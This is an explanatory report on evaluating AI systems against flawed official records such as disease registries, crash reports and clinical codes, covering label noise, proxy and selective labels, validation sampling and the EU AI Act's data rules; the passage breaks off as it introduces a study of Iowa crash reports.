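# Evaluating AI systems when the official records used as ground truth are unreliable

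## What a score against official records measures

Developers and regulators usually evaluate an AI system by comparing its outputs with answers they take to be correct. For many systems that deal with people, places or economies, those answers come from official records, such as cancer registries, hospital diagnosis codes, police reports, censuses and national accounts. Machine-learning researchers call these answers "ground truth", but they can be wrong or incomplete. Registries miss patients, victims leave crimes unreported, census offices estimate the households they cannot reach, and statistical agencies revise past growth figures. An evaluation based on these records measures how often a system agrees with them, including where they are wrong.

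Every such evaluation involves a target, a recorded label, a system's output and a score. The target is the real-world fact that the system should predict or detect, such as whether a person has diabetes or whether a crash injured someone. The recorded label is the official record of that fact, which may be wrong or missing. The output is the system's answer for the same person or event. The evaluator rarely sees the target and computes the score from the output and the recorded label alone. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) therefore distinguishes a classifier's "risk", which is how often it errs against the truth, from its "disagreement rate", which is how often it differs from labels that may be faulty. Both use the same formula, so the evaluator cannot tell from the calculation alone which one it has produced.

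Most official records are administrative data, which an organisation keeps to run a service or enforce a rule. *What is administrative data?*, a guide from ADR UK, a British programme that opens such data to researchers, gives exam results, hospital visits and tax records as examples. These records cover everyone who comes into contact with a service, which few surveys do, but they leave out people who never make contact. Staff also fill them in for the purposes of the service. *Quality Assurance of Administrative Data (QAAD)* (2015), from the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, cautions that checks made after collection achieve little if the underlying entries are poor.

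The gap between target and label can be large. UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 volunteers, tested every participant's blood at enrolment, whether or not a doctor had a reason to order a test. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared those results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. Among people whose blood values fell in the disease range, 19% had no record of diabetes, 32% had no record of chronic kidney disease and 62% had no record of anaemia. But a single abnormal value is not a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably leave a borderline one uncoded. Among people with unrecorded anaemia-range values, 23% of those with the mildest values and 54% of those with the most severe received a diagnosis or prescription within five years. Some of the 62% therefore count as missed cases only if the evaluator's target is "haemoglobin below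 the threshold" rather than "anaemia that a doctor would treat". The evaluator has to choose between these targets before calling the record wrong.

### The scores and their two versions

Prevalence is the share of people who truly have the condition. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true cases that a system flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Precision is the share of its flags that are true cases.

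Record sensitivity is the share of true cases that the record marks as cases, and record specificity is the share of non-cases that it marks as non-cases. Because the record can be wrong, each of the system's scores has two versions. The true score compares the system with the target, and the apparent score compares it with the recorded label. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2023) uses t for the test result, y for the true state and r for the reference result. In this notation, true sensitivity is P(t=1 | y=1), the probability of a positive result given the disease, and apparent sensitivity is P(t=1 | r=1), the probability of a positive result given a positive reference.

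### A worked example

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 1,000 have a condition that an official registry tracks (prevalence 10%). The registry lists 700 of these cases (record sensitivity 70%) and wrongly lists 90 of the 9,000 healthy people (record specificity 99%). An AI system flags 800 of the cases (sensitivity 80%) and 450 of the healthy people (specificity 95%). The two sets of errors are assumed to be conditionally independent, meaning that among people with the same true status, the system is equally likely to flag those the registry lists and those it omits. Under this assumption, the system flags 80% of the listed cases and 80% of the omitted ones.

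| True status | In the registry? | People | System flags | System does not flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Yes | 700 | 560 | 140 |
| Case | No | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Non-case | Yes | 90 | 4.5 | 85.5 |
| Non-case | No | 8,910 | 445.5 | 8,464.5 |

(The half-people are averages.) An evaluator who has only the registry cannot see the column for true status. Everyone in the registry counts as a case and everyone else as a non-case, which leaves this two-by-two table:

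| | In the registry | Not in the registry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags | 564.5 | 685.5 | 1,250 |
| System does not flag | 225.5 | 8,524.5 | 8,750 |
| Total | 790 | 9,210 | 10,000 |

Apparent sensitivity is 564.5 out of 790, or 71.5%, compared with a true 80%. Apparent precision is 564.5 out of 1,250, or 45%, compared with a true 64%. Apparent specificity is 92.6% instead of 95%, and apparent prevalence is 7.9% instead of 10%.

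Different faults in the registry lower apparent precision and apparent sensitivity. Apparent precision falls because the system correctly flagged 240 people whom the registry had missed, and the evaluator counts them as false alarms. Apparent sensitivity falls because 90 of the 790 people in the registry are healthy, and the system correctly leaves nearly all of them unflagged, which the evaluator counts as misses. The registry's 300 omissions do not affect apparent sensitivity here because, under independence, the 700 listed cases are a fair sample of all cases. Apparent sensitivity is therefore a weighted average of the true sensitivity (80%, with weight 700/790) and the false-alarm rate (5%, with weight 90/790).

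The weights depend on prevalence. If only 100 of the 10,000 people had the condition, the same registry would list 70 of them alongside 99 healthy people, and the same system's apparent sensitivity would drop to 36%. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows that sensitivity is unaffected by prevalence only when the reference is perfect, a condition that textbooks often omit. The effect is strong even with labels that seem good. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 cases in which a language model produced the labels from radiology reports. At 10% prevalence, when the labels caught every true case and had 90% specificity, a flawless diagnostic system scored a sensitivity of about 53%.

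### Four ways for labels to be wrong

How far an evaluator can trust an apparent score depends on what the label errors are related to. The mildest kind is random error, where every label has the same chance, η, of being wrong. A system's rate of disagreement with the labels is then η + (1 − 2η) × its true error rate. With 10% of labels wrong, a system that errs on 5% of people disagrees with the labels on 14%, and one that errs on 10% disagrees on 18%. Both systems look worse than they are and the gap between them shrinks, but the better one still scores better. Diochnos explains that learning from randomly mislabelled data works because this ordering is preserved on average when η is below one half.

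Official records seldom err this evenly. In the registry example, the registry gets 30% of cases wrong but only 1% of non-cases. Scores against it can then rank systems in the wrong order, even with independent errors. When a system misses a case, it creates a disagreement with the registry 70% of the time and removes one 30% of the time, a net increase of 0.4 disagreements on average. The same calculation gives 0.98 for a false alarm, so scoring against the registry penalises missed cases less than false alarms. The system above makes 650 mistakes (200 missed cases and 450 false alarms), while a second system makes 700 (400 missed cases and 300 false alarms). The first system is more accurate, but it has 911 disagreements with the registry and the second has only 844.

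Errors can also depend on group or place. *Fair-OBNC* (2024), a paper on correcting labels for fairness, defines group-dependent error as error where the chance of a wrong label depends on both a person's true class and their group. Jeong and colleagues found something close to this in the Biobank data. They used age, sex, recent contact with a doctor and similar facts to predict how likely each person with blood test results in the diabetes range was to have a record of diabetes. Among the tenth of people with the lowest predicted chance, 20% had a record, compared with 98% of the highest tenth.

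The most troublesome errors are those that the label shares with the system. They arise when both draw on the same evidence or when the system learned from the record. In the registry example, the system might instead find 630 of the 700 listed cases but only 30 of the 300 omitted ones, perhaps because both the system and the registry depend on people having seen a doctor. Its results for healthy people stay the same.

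| | Independent errors | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity | 80% | 66% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 71.5% | 80.3% |
| True precision | 64% | 59.5% |
| Apparent precision | 45.2% | 57.2% |

The system finds 660 of 1,000 cases, so its true sensitivity has dropped to 66%, but its apparent sensitivity has risen to 80.3% because it finds 634.5 of the 790 people in the registry. An evaluator choosing between the two systems by their registry scores would pick the worse one on both measures. Scoring against the registry still slightly understates the shared-miss system's precision, so the same labels can overstate a system's performance on one measure and understate it on another.

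### Errors in both directions

Foody gives a purer example of the same contrast. A classifier with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% is scored against a reference that is wrong about 10% of people, at 10% prevalence. The reference calls 180 of every 1,000 people positive. If the errors are independent, the classifier also calls 90 of those 180 positive, for an apparent sensitivity of 50%. If the classifier repeats every one of the reference's errors, it calls 170 of them positive, for an apparent sensitivity of 94%. Neither figure is close to the true 80%, and the reference is equally inaccurate in both cases. Complete overlap of errors is an extreme assumption, but it shows how far the score can move.

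Reviews of disagreements between AI systems and registries regularly find registry mistakes that had counted against the system. *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence* (2026) reports a review of 134 disagreements in which misclassification by the registry was the most common explanation, ahead of model error. The share of disagreements caused by registry mistakes varies a good deal from place to place, so a disagreement with a good system is not enough to show that the record is wrong. *Development and Application of Deep Learning Models for Case Finding* (2026), on a hospital cancer registry in Thailand, reports a review of 100 disagreements in which only 5 were cancers that the registrars had missed and the model had caught. Another 41 were false alarms by the model, mostly on benign reports containing cancer-related words.

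Overstatement is harder to spot, because errors shared by the system and the records produce no disagreement to review. The US emergency authorisation of the BinaxNOW rapid COVID-19 test rested on a comparison with PCR, a laboratory test that misses some infections. Measured against PCR, the rapid test missed 15.4% of cases. Assuming that PCR finds 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, Obradović estimated the true figure at 20% to 23.9%. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that detect inflammation at the root of a tooth. In 34 of them, the label was a person's reading of the same image the system received, or its origin was unclear. Both the person and the system miss a lesion that the image does not show. One commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92.3% against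 readers of the same image and 47.9% against blinded readings of three-dimensional scans. The two studies also differed in size and patients, so the reference standard may explain only part of the gap.

Training on the record has the same effect on a system. Jeong and colleagues trained one set of models on recorded diagnoses and another on blood tests, then looked for people with disease-range values and no diagnosis. The models trained on diagnoses found 23–29% fewer of them. For anaemia, the model that ranked first at predicting later diagnoses ranked last at identifying people whose haemoglobin was already low, because it had learned whom doctors would diagnose. Language models that grade other language models have a similar problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong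 answers that it would have given too.

The data in an ordinary evaluation cannot show which of these situations holds. As Obradović points out, the correlation between a system's errors and the label's errors has to be calculated among people with the same true status, which nobody has observed. An evaluator has to get that information from another source.

### What accuracy, fairness and safety need from the label

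How much an evaluator has to find out about the record depends on the claim being made. To make a claim about accuracy, the evaluator needs the record's sensitivity and specificity, plus some reason to think that its errors are independent of the system's. The evaluator can then reverse the arithmetic in the registry example to calculate true scores from apparent ones. Ranking two systems sometimes requires less information, but the record's errors must still affect both systems equally, as the 911 and 844 disagreements show.

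Fairness claims compare groups, so the evaluator needs the record's error rates within each group. A record with modest overall error can still create a gap between groups or conceal one. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this kind of distortion a "biased ruler effect". In one experiment, as the researchers corrupted more of one group's labels, the measured gap between groups shrank from 11.4% to 10.0% while the true gap kept growing. Unreliable labels can also hide unfairness behind a high score. Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, studied models that rate the quality of classroom teaching. Some reached "super-human" results on standard measures, but racial biases in both the models and the human raters emerged only from methods that accounted for unreliable labels.

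Safety claims mostly rest on counts of rare events, such as injuries or serious errors, and the completeness of the records matters most for these counts. An unreported injury lowers the count as much as a prevented one. A comparison between an AI system and the people it replaces is also fair only if events involving either are about equally likely to be reported. If a company must log every minor collision of its driverless cars while human drivers settle theirs at the roadside, the company's count includes minor collisions that the human count leaves out.

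## Tracing how a record came to be made

A company's collision log and a police file differ because different people write them, follow different rules, and hear about events in different ways. An evaluator can find out much of this before computing any score by reading the forms and coding manuals and having a few conversations with the staff who fill in the forms. Doing so usually shows whether the score is likely to be too high or too low.

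The work starts with one sentence that states the target without mentioning the record. In the registry example, the target could be "everyone in the town who has the condition on 1 January". Defining it as "everyone in the registry" would make the registry right by definition. For a crash at dusk, "whether it was dark" and "which lighting code the officer entered" are different targets. An agency that wants to know why people crash needs the first, but a road agency that only wants to automate its data entry may reasonably choose the second, in which case the official database holds the correct answers.

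### From event to label

The evaluator then follows an event along the path to the published file. Someone has to notice and report it. An official records it, and a coder turns the description into a category. A data team links the entry to other files, and an agency publishes the result. At each stage the evaluator asks which cases are lost, which are wrongly included, and why. The table applies these questions to the registry example, with invented numbers that account for its 300 missing cases and 90 wrong entries.

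| Stage | What goes wrong | Cases lost | Healthy people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | People have no symptoms or ignore them | 200 | 0 |
| Reported | People feel ill but never see a doctor | 60 | 0 |
| Recorded | A doctor writes down the wrong diagnosis | 10 | 20 |
| Coded | A clerk picks a neighbouring code, or enters a suspected case as confirmed | 15 | 60 |
| Linked | A notification goes to the wrong person's file | 10 | 10 |
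| Published | The registry closes the year before late notifications arrive | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 300 | 90 |

The stage at which cases drop out matters as much as the total. Here 260 of the 300 missing people never saw a doctor, so a system that reads doctors' notes cannot find them either. If it finds 30 of the other 40, it is the shared-miss system from the previous section, whose apparent sensitivity was well above its true one. Suppose instead that bad codes and failed links had removed all 300 after a doctor wrote up the case. Record sensitivity would still be 70%, but the system would probably find the missing cases about as often as the listed ones, and its errors would be close to independent of the registry's.

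Information can be missing from either the coded fields of a record or its written account. In *Estimating Uncoded Crash Factors with Tabular Foundation and System One Models*, Rafe and Das (2026) compared the coded fields of Texas crash reports from 2017 to 2025 with the officers' written accounts in the same reports. They used a language model to read about 230,000 accounts, corrected its readings with human judgments, and used a statistical model to scale the results up to the state. The accounts mention phone use in an estimated 15,074 crashes that injured or killed someone, while the coded field shows 7,340. For unbelted occupants, the coded field shows more crashes than the accounts, 57,657 compared with 9,617, partly because the field describes drivers and the accounts describe anyone in the vehicle.

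Some of these gaps come from the form's rules rather than mistakes. Texas instructs its police to code only one alcohol result, to record portable breath test results only in the written account, and to treat contributing factors as the investigator's opinion. An evaluator who has not read those instructions could easily count a correctly completed form as an error.

The later stages lose records too. The file of written accounts that Rafe and Das used covered only crashes with map coordinates, which left out 484,462 crashes. Another 99,332, mostly from before the state changed its report form in 2020, were excluded because their accounts were empty or very short. The excluded crashes were milder on average (0.17% were fatal, compared with 0.64% of the rest), but they included 997 fatal ones. Testing a system on the remaining file therefore means testing it on a somewhat more severe set of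 crashes than Texas had.

Financial incentives can also bias the coding stage in one direction. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) cites research on Medicare, the US health programme for older people. Private Medicare plans receive more money for patients with more recorded diagnoses, and their members have risk scores 6–16% higher than under the traditional scheme, which mostly pays per service. Some of the difference may be exaggeration, and some may be real illness that doctors in the traditional scheme have no reason to record. The two sets of labels are therefore not comparable, but the difference in scores doesn't show which set is closer to the truth.

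### When the label measures something else

Often nobody records what a tool is meant to predict, so evaluators use a recorded event that tends to go with it, called a proxy label. Courts do not know who reoffends, so the tools that advise them predict re-arrest. Health systems do not record how much care a person needs, so some tools that pick patients for extra help have predicted what their care will cost.

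*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) offers a causal diagram for working out what can go wrong with a proxy. Arrows in the diagram show what influences what. It shows the target, the recorded label, and the decision that people make with the system's help, such as granting bail, separately. It also separates the facts that the system has from those that only the human decision-maker has, such as the impression a defendant makes in court.

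The evaluator then checks whether the decision can change the outcome. A system that estimates the nutritional content of food does not change the food, so the only concern on their list is outcome measurement error, meaning that the label systematically differs from the target. Bail, loans and medical treatment do change what happens next, and then four more problems can arise:

- **Intervention effects:** the decision alters the outcome that the system was predicting.
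- **Selective labels:** the outcome is visible only for people who received one of the possible decisions.
- **Selection bias:** past decisions favoured some kinds of people, who are then over-represented among the known outcomes.
- **Confounding:** facts missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome.

These problems combine when cost of care is used as a proxy for medical need. An audit by Obermeyer and colleagues found that cost was a poor measure of need in an algorithm that chose patients for a special care programme. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed the case and separated patients already in the programme from the rest. Among patients outside the programme, the cost label missed 39% of those with high need and wrongly marked 37% of the others as high-need. Among enrolled patients, it missed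 13% of those with high need and wrongly marked 64% of the others. A likely reason is that enrolled patients get closer supervision, which costs money whatever their need.

Suppose 20% of each group truly has high need. With these error rates, the cost label would mark 42% of patients outside the programme and 69% of those in it as high-need. A system that only recognised who was already enrolled would therefore appear to predict need. Because the label's error rates differ between the two groups, they also change when the hospital changes its admission policy, so an evaluator cannot safely reuse rates from an earlier year.

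Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which Chouldechova and colleagues devised for child-welfare tools. The evaluator imagines a system that predicts the recorded label perfectly, then lists the concerns that remain. If the label is re-arrest, this perfect system would still give a low risk score to someone who offends often and never gets caught. It would also give a high score to some people mainly because they live where the police make many arrests. Predicting re-arrest more accurately would not fix either problem.

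They also suggest a data-based check called outcome cross-validation, in which the developer trains the system on one proxy and tests it on others that experts consider reasonable. A child-welfare agency, for instance, might have records of confirmed abuse, repeat referrals, foster placements and hospital visits. Good results across all of them are some evidence that the proxy tracks the target. The evidence is weaker if several of the outcomes depend on the same caseworkers' decisions, so hospital visits are probably the most useful of the four.

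Cost is the right target for a finance department that wants to forecast spending. Using it as a proxy becomes a problem when a developer reports a score for predicting cost as a score for predicting need.

### When an earlier decision determines who has a label

A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. Courts see whether a defendant offends on bail only if a judge releases them, and child-welfare agencies see some outcomes, such as foster placement, only for families they chose to investigate. In each case, the test set contains only people whom an earlier decision-maker chose to lend to, release or investigate.

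Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a loan, the bank approves 600 of them, and 60 of those default. A new system flagged 30 of the 60 as risky, so its sensitivity on the available data is 50%. Suppose also that 120 of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted. If the system flags 100 of these, its sensitivity over all applicants is 130 out of 180, or 72%. If it flags only 40, its sensitivity is 39%. Both results are plausible, because the refused applicants may have been obvious risks that any system would spot, or they may be unlike anyone in the system's training data. The evaluator can't determine which from the bank's records.

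The evaluator can sometimes repair this by giving more weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. If the bank approved one in five applicants of a certain type, each approved applicant of that type counts five times. The method requires two assumptions, which the second paper by Guerdan and colleagues states formally. Every type of applicant must have had some chance of either decision, and the decision must not have depended on anything relevant that is missing from the data. The second assumption is hard to defend where a loan officer met the applicant, because two people with identical files may have received different answers after one mentioned losing a job.

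Helping someone can also make a correct prediction about them look wrong. If a system predicts that a patient will have a heart attack and the hospital prevents it with treatment, the record counts the prediction as a false alarm. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that systems built and tested on such records underestimate the risk of the high-risk people who would benefit most from help. Before using a label from these records, the evaluator should ask who decided which cases to examine or treat, and based on what information.

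### When label and system share a source

The evaluator should trace the origins of both the label and the system's inputs. If both come from the same document, a system that repeats a mistake in that document will be marked correct. The dental studies in the previous section had this problem whenever a reader labelled the same image that the system received. This is harder to notice with official databases, because the label is stored in a different file from the inputs, often from a different agency.

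Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, tested six language models on fatal crashes in Arkansas from 2015 to 2025. Each model read the officer's account of a crash, 35 words on average, and filled in six fields: collision type, whether a pedestrian or cyclist was involved, intersection type, whether the crash was related to a work zone, road surface, and lighting. The researchers instructed the models to return an "unknown" code if the account did not settle a field. They then compared the answers with the state's official database for the 4,194 crashes they could match.

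They also scored two very simple methods. One always gives the most common code in the database. The other searches the account for words such as "rear-end" or "pedestrian" and gives a fixed answer when it finds none. The table shows both alongside three of the six models. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what is expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

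| Method | Agreement with database | Cohen's kappa | Fields given a definite code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest code | 76.5% | 0.00 | 100% |
| Keyword rules | 57.1% | 0.26 | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 (High) | 38.5% | 0.28 | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.0% | 0.24 | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.7% | 0.10 | 25% |

Assigning every crash the most common code for each field gives the highest raw agreement because most fatal crashes share the same codes. For example, 97.9% had nothing to do with a work zone. The models score lower mainly because "unknown" counted as a disagreement whenever the database held a definite code. All six returned "unknown" for light conditions on 99.5% of crashes, presumably because officers tick a box for the light and seldom mention it in their written account. When GPT-5.5 (High) gave a definite code, it matched the database 88.7% of the time. It also beat the most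 common code on fields that officers tend to write about, with 97.5% against 87.1% for pedestrians and cyclists and 78.8% against 54.5% for the type of collision.

The figure of 38.5% is weak evidence of how well the model reads, because it also depends on how much officers write down and how the researchers chose to score caution. The test conditions may also have lowered the models' scores, since each model received a whole year of accounts in one upload and was run once with one prompt. But the keyword rules did about as well as the best model on kappa, and without that comparison a reader might have concluded that the models were doing more than simple text matching.

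Bharati and colleagues describe their results as agreement and make no claim about accuracy, partly because nobody had independently checked the official codes. A disagreement could be the model's mistake, the coder's mistake, or the result of pairing an account with the wrong record. The two files had no common crash number, so the researchers paired them by date, time within five minutes, and road name, which matched 75% of the accounts. Restricting the test to crashes with identical times changed agreement by less than 0.4 percentage points, which suggests that bad matches had little effect, although the researchers did not check a sample of pairs by hand.

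The written account of each crash and the coded fields come from the same police report, and one officer may have written both. If the officer mistakes a driver's seizure for drunkenness, the error can enter both the account and the code, and a model that repeats it will agree with the database. Agreement may therefore be higher than it would be against independent evidence, and the study cannot show by how much. Some fields could be checked independently. Sunset times would settle most questions about darkness, and weather records would help with the road surface. For the rest, the researchers propose that blinded reviewers read 400 to 600 of the crashes.

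### Separating coding errors from coding style

Two coders may code the same note differently without either making a mistake. Clinical coders turn a doctor's note into billing codes, choosing from about 72,000 diagnosis codes. Shing and colleagues at Amazon took 110 notes that two teams had coded separately. Of all the codes that either team assigned, 73% were assigned by both. Two clinical coders then judged whether each code was defensible, giving a reason for each rejection. They accepted 89.8% of one team's codes and 86.4% of the other's.

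Removing the rejected codes raised the overlap between the teams only to 77%, so mistakes don't fully explain the disagreement. In one case, the teams coded the same complaint at different levels of specificity, one team added an administrative code, and the other added a code for the patient's quadriplegia. The reviewer accepted all four codes. Shing and colleagues call this remaining difference coding style, meaning a coder's or hospital's habits about what to include and how much evidence to require.

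The 77% probably overstates how much of the gap comes from style. Reviewers could reject codes that a team had assigned, but the audit did not mark codes that a team had wrongly omitted. These omissions lower the overlap, and removing the rejected codes does not correct for them, so some of the remaining 23 points may be error.

There is better evidence that coding style affects scores. The researchers described each dataset's coding habits in a few paragraphs and gave the description to a language model along with the note. They measured the result with F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number out of 100. With the description, F1 rose from 28.8 to 55.2 on outpatient notes from several hospitals, and from 47.7 to 69.6 against one of the two teams' codes for the shared notes. Four coding methods had average scores between 39 and 49 without the description and between 52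 and 56 with it. On hospital inpatient notes, F1 fell from 48.8 to 46.1, perhaps because the researchers had designed their list of habits around outpatient notes.

A comparison of two coding products against one hospital's codes may thus mostly show which product's habits are closer to that hospital's. The remedy depends on how the evaluation defines its target. If the target is "the codes this hospital would assign", the evaluator should describe the hospital's habits to every system before testing. If it is "codes that a competent coder could defend", a single set of official codes is too narrow an answer key, and experts have to judge the systems' other answers.

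### What EU law asks of test data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets data rules for "high-risk" AI systems. In the amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), test data must fit the system's intended purpose, adequately represent the people or situations the system will meet, and contain as few errors and gaps as possible. One of the act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, applies this to the labels as well, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

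Article 10 also covers much of what the chain audit produces. Providers need practices that address where the data came from, how they were collected, and the assumptions about what they "are supposed to measure and represent". They must also look for biases that could harm people and identify gaps that would prevent compliance. These duties apply to test data even when a system is not trained on data.

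The article sets no maximum error rate and makes no exception for official sources. A provider that tests on a registry with 70% sensitivity might comply if no better data exist and the provider has examined the gaps, but the text is unclear on this. Technical standards may clarify it, since a system that conforms to the EU's harmonised standards counts as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are still in development.

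These delays are part of the reason the EU postponed the rules, and Article 10 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, sets Article 10's start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

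## Re-checking a sample of the records

Tracing a record shows where errors probably enter, but not how many there are. To estimate the number, the evaluator asks reviewers to re-check a subset of the records, called a validation sample, against better evidence. A well-drawn sample lets the evaluator estimate record sensitivity and record specificity.

### Evidence, blinding and disputes

Reviewers need better evidence than the people who made the record had, however expert the reviewers are. In the registry example, 260 of the 300 missing people never saw a doctor. Specialists who re-read the town's medical files could find at most the other 40. They would then estimate record sensitivity at about 95% (700 out of 740) instead of 70%. To find the 260, someone has to examine people who have no file. If nobody can get better evidence, the evaluator has to compare several imperfect sources.

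Reviewers should also not know the recorded label or the system's answer. *Protocol for determining the diagnostic validity of physical examination maneuvers*, a plan for a study of shoulder examinations, lists this among the basic criteria for such studies. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) suggests why it matters. It audits the answer key of MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether language models can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. One physician read seven answers that a language model had flagged as wrong, along with the model's criticisms, and agreed that all seven were wrong. When physicians worked out 50 disputed scores without seeing the existing answers, their scores matched the model's on only 37. The two sets of items differ, so blinding may not explain the whole gap.

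Two reviewers should judge each record separately, with a third to settle disputes. The evaluator should keep the original votes, because frequent disputes mean the final rulings are less certain. Reviewers also need a "cannot tell" option. Dropping the undecided records would remove the hardest ones, so it is safer to calculate the result twice, counting them first as wrong and then as right. If reviewers confirm 170 of 200 recorded cases, reject 20 and cannot decide on 10, between 85% and 90% of the 200 are right.

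### How the draw decides what can be estimated

Experts' time is expensive, so evaluators often re-check equal numbers of recorded cases and recorded non-cases. *Common misconceptions about validation studies* (2020) explains that the way records are sampled determines which error rates can be validly estimated. Investigators can sample by true status, by recorded label or at random. The table shows the average result of 400 re-checks in the registry example under each design, before any adjustment and assuming the reviewers are always right.

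| People re-checked | Listed people who are cases | Record sensitivity | Record specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 at random | 88.6% | 70% | 99% |
| 200 listed, 200 unlisted | 88.6% | 96.5% | 89.5% |
| 200 cases, 200 non-cases | 98.6% | 70% | 99% |

Random sampling gives correct estimates on average, but only about 40 of the 400 people would be cases, so the estimate of record sensitivity could easily be off by 14 percentage points. Sampling by true status requires a separate list of cases, such as the results of a screening survey. A list of hospital patients would not work, because people who see doctors are more likely to be in the registry.

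Sampling by recorded label gives correct estimates of the share of listed people who are cases and the share of unlisted people who are not. It overstates the registry's sensitivity, the share of cases it lists, because half the sample comes from listed people, who are only 8% of the town. About 177 of the 200 listed people and six or seven of the 200 unlisted people are cases, so the registry seems to list nearly every case.

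To fix this, the evaluator weights each group to match its real size. Each listed person in the sample stands for 3.95 people (790 ÷ 200), and each unlisted person stands for about 46 (9,210 ÷ 200). After weighting, the sample represents 700 listed cases and 300 missed ones, which gives the correct 70%.

In *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024) work through a similar example for software that identifies patients with a disease. The software marks 100 of 1,100 patients as positive, and reviewers check 50 positives and 50 negatives. They confirm 49 of the positives and find 3 missed cases among the negatives. Sensitivity in the checked sample is 94.2%, but weighting the sample to represent all 1,100 patients lowers it to 62%.

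The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 68% for the corrected sensitivity, which is much too narrow for an estimate that depends on three missed cases. Its interval for the share of negatives that are correct, 83.8% to 97.9%, implies between 21 and 162 missed cases among the 1,000 negatives, so sensitivity could be from about 38% to 82%.

### How many records to re-check

The registry example has the same problem. If reviewers re-check 200 unlisted people, the weighted estimate of record sensitivity is 84% if they find three missed cases and 60% if they find ten. Chance alone would produce a count of three or fewer, or ten or more, over a fifth of the time.

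Of the 9,210 people the registry does not list, 300 are missed cases, or about one in 31. Re-checking about 90 unlisted people at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case. Finding one would show that the registry misses people, but not how many. Finding all 300 would mean re-checking nearly all 9,210.

Suppose the evaluator wants to estimate the number of missed cases to within 60 either way, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the sample size is 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d², where p is the share of missed cases (3.26%) and d is the margin as a share of the group (60 ÷ 9,210, or 0.65%). This gives a sample of about 2,850. Because that is a large part of the group, a standard correction reduces it to about 2,180. Reviewers would find about 71 missed cases in the sample, and the evaluator could estimate record sensitivity at between about 66% and 74%.

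The evaluator can reduce this number by using a model's output to divide the unlisted people into groups (strata). In the example, the AI system flags about 685 of them, and 240 (35%) of those are missed cases, compared with only 60 (0.7%) of the other 8,525. A standard rule, Neyman allocation, assigns re-checks to each stratum in proportion to its size times √(p(1 − p)), a measure of variation in which p is the share of missed cases in the stratum. About 295 re-checks then go to flagged people and 645 to unflagged people. These 940 re-checks give roughly the same margin as 2,180 random ones. The margin is approximate because reviewers would find only four or five cases among the unflagged people, so planning for more re-checks would be sensible.

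The reduction in re-checks depends on the system's errors being independent of the registry's. The shared-miss system from the first section flags only 30 of the 300 missed cases, which leaves 270 among about 8,735 unflagged people. Reaching the same margin of error then takes about 2,160 re-checks, so grouping people by that system's output reduces the number of re-checks by almost nothing. The estimate would still be valid because reviewers sample both the flagged and unflagged groups.

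In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure that uses previous results to choose which record to re-check next. They tested it on 33,403 species labels from Kenyan wildlife records, of a kind that can determine payments to landowners. The procedure needed a median of 603 re-checks to estimate the overall error rate to within two percentage points, compared with 4,154 for a conservative random-sampling formula and 1,481 for a textbook approximation. Inaccurate predictions about where the errors are slow the procedure but do not invalidate its result. Its intervals also remain valid whenever the auditor stops, whereas an ordinary interval does not if the auditor keeps checking until the result looks precise enough.

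But the overall error rate is often the wrong thing to estimate. The registry has 390 wrong entries among 10,000 people, an error rate of only 3.9%, yet it misses 30% of cases. In the Kenyan data, the biodiversity score was 8.16 with the original labels and 4.94 with the experts' labels. Mistaking cattle for a lion can change this score much more than confusing two common species, because it can add a rare species. The procedure can also direct re-checks to the errors that most affect a chosen score, such as sensitivity for a single species.

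### When experts disagree

These calculations assume that the reviewers are right, but two studies of Iowa police crash reports suggest that this can be a poor assumption. In both, four experts decided from an officer's written account whether a crash was related to an intersection, and the researchers compared the experts' answers with the coded field.

In *Accuracy is Not Agreement*, Bhagat, Shihab and Sharma (2025) used 50 accounts and tested five smaller text models and four large language models. The table shows five of these nine models.

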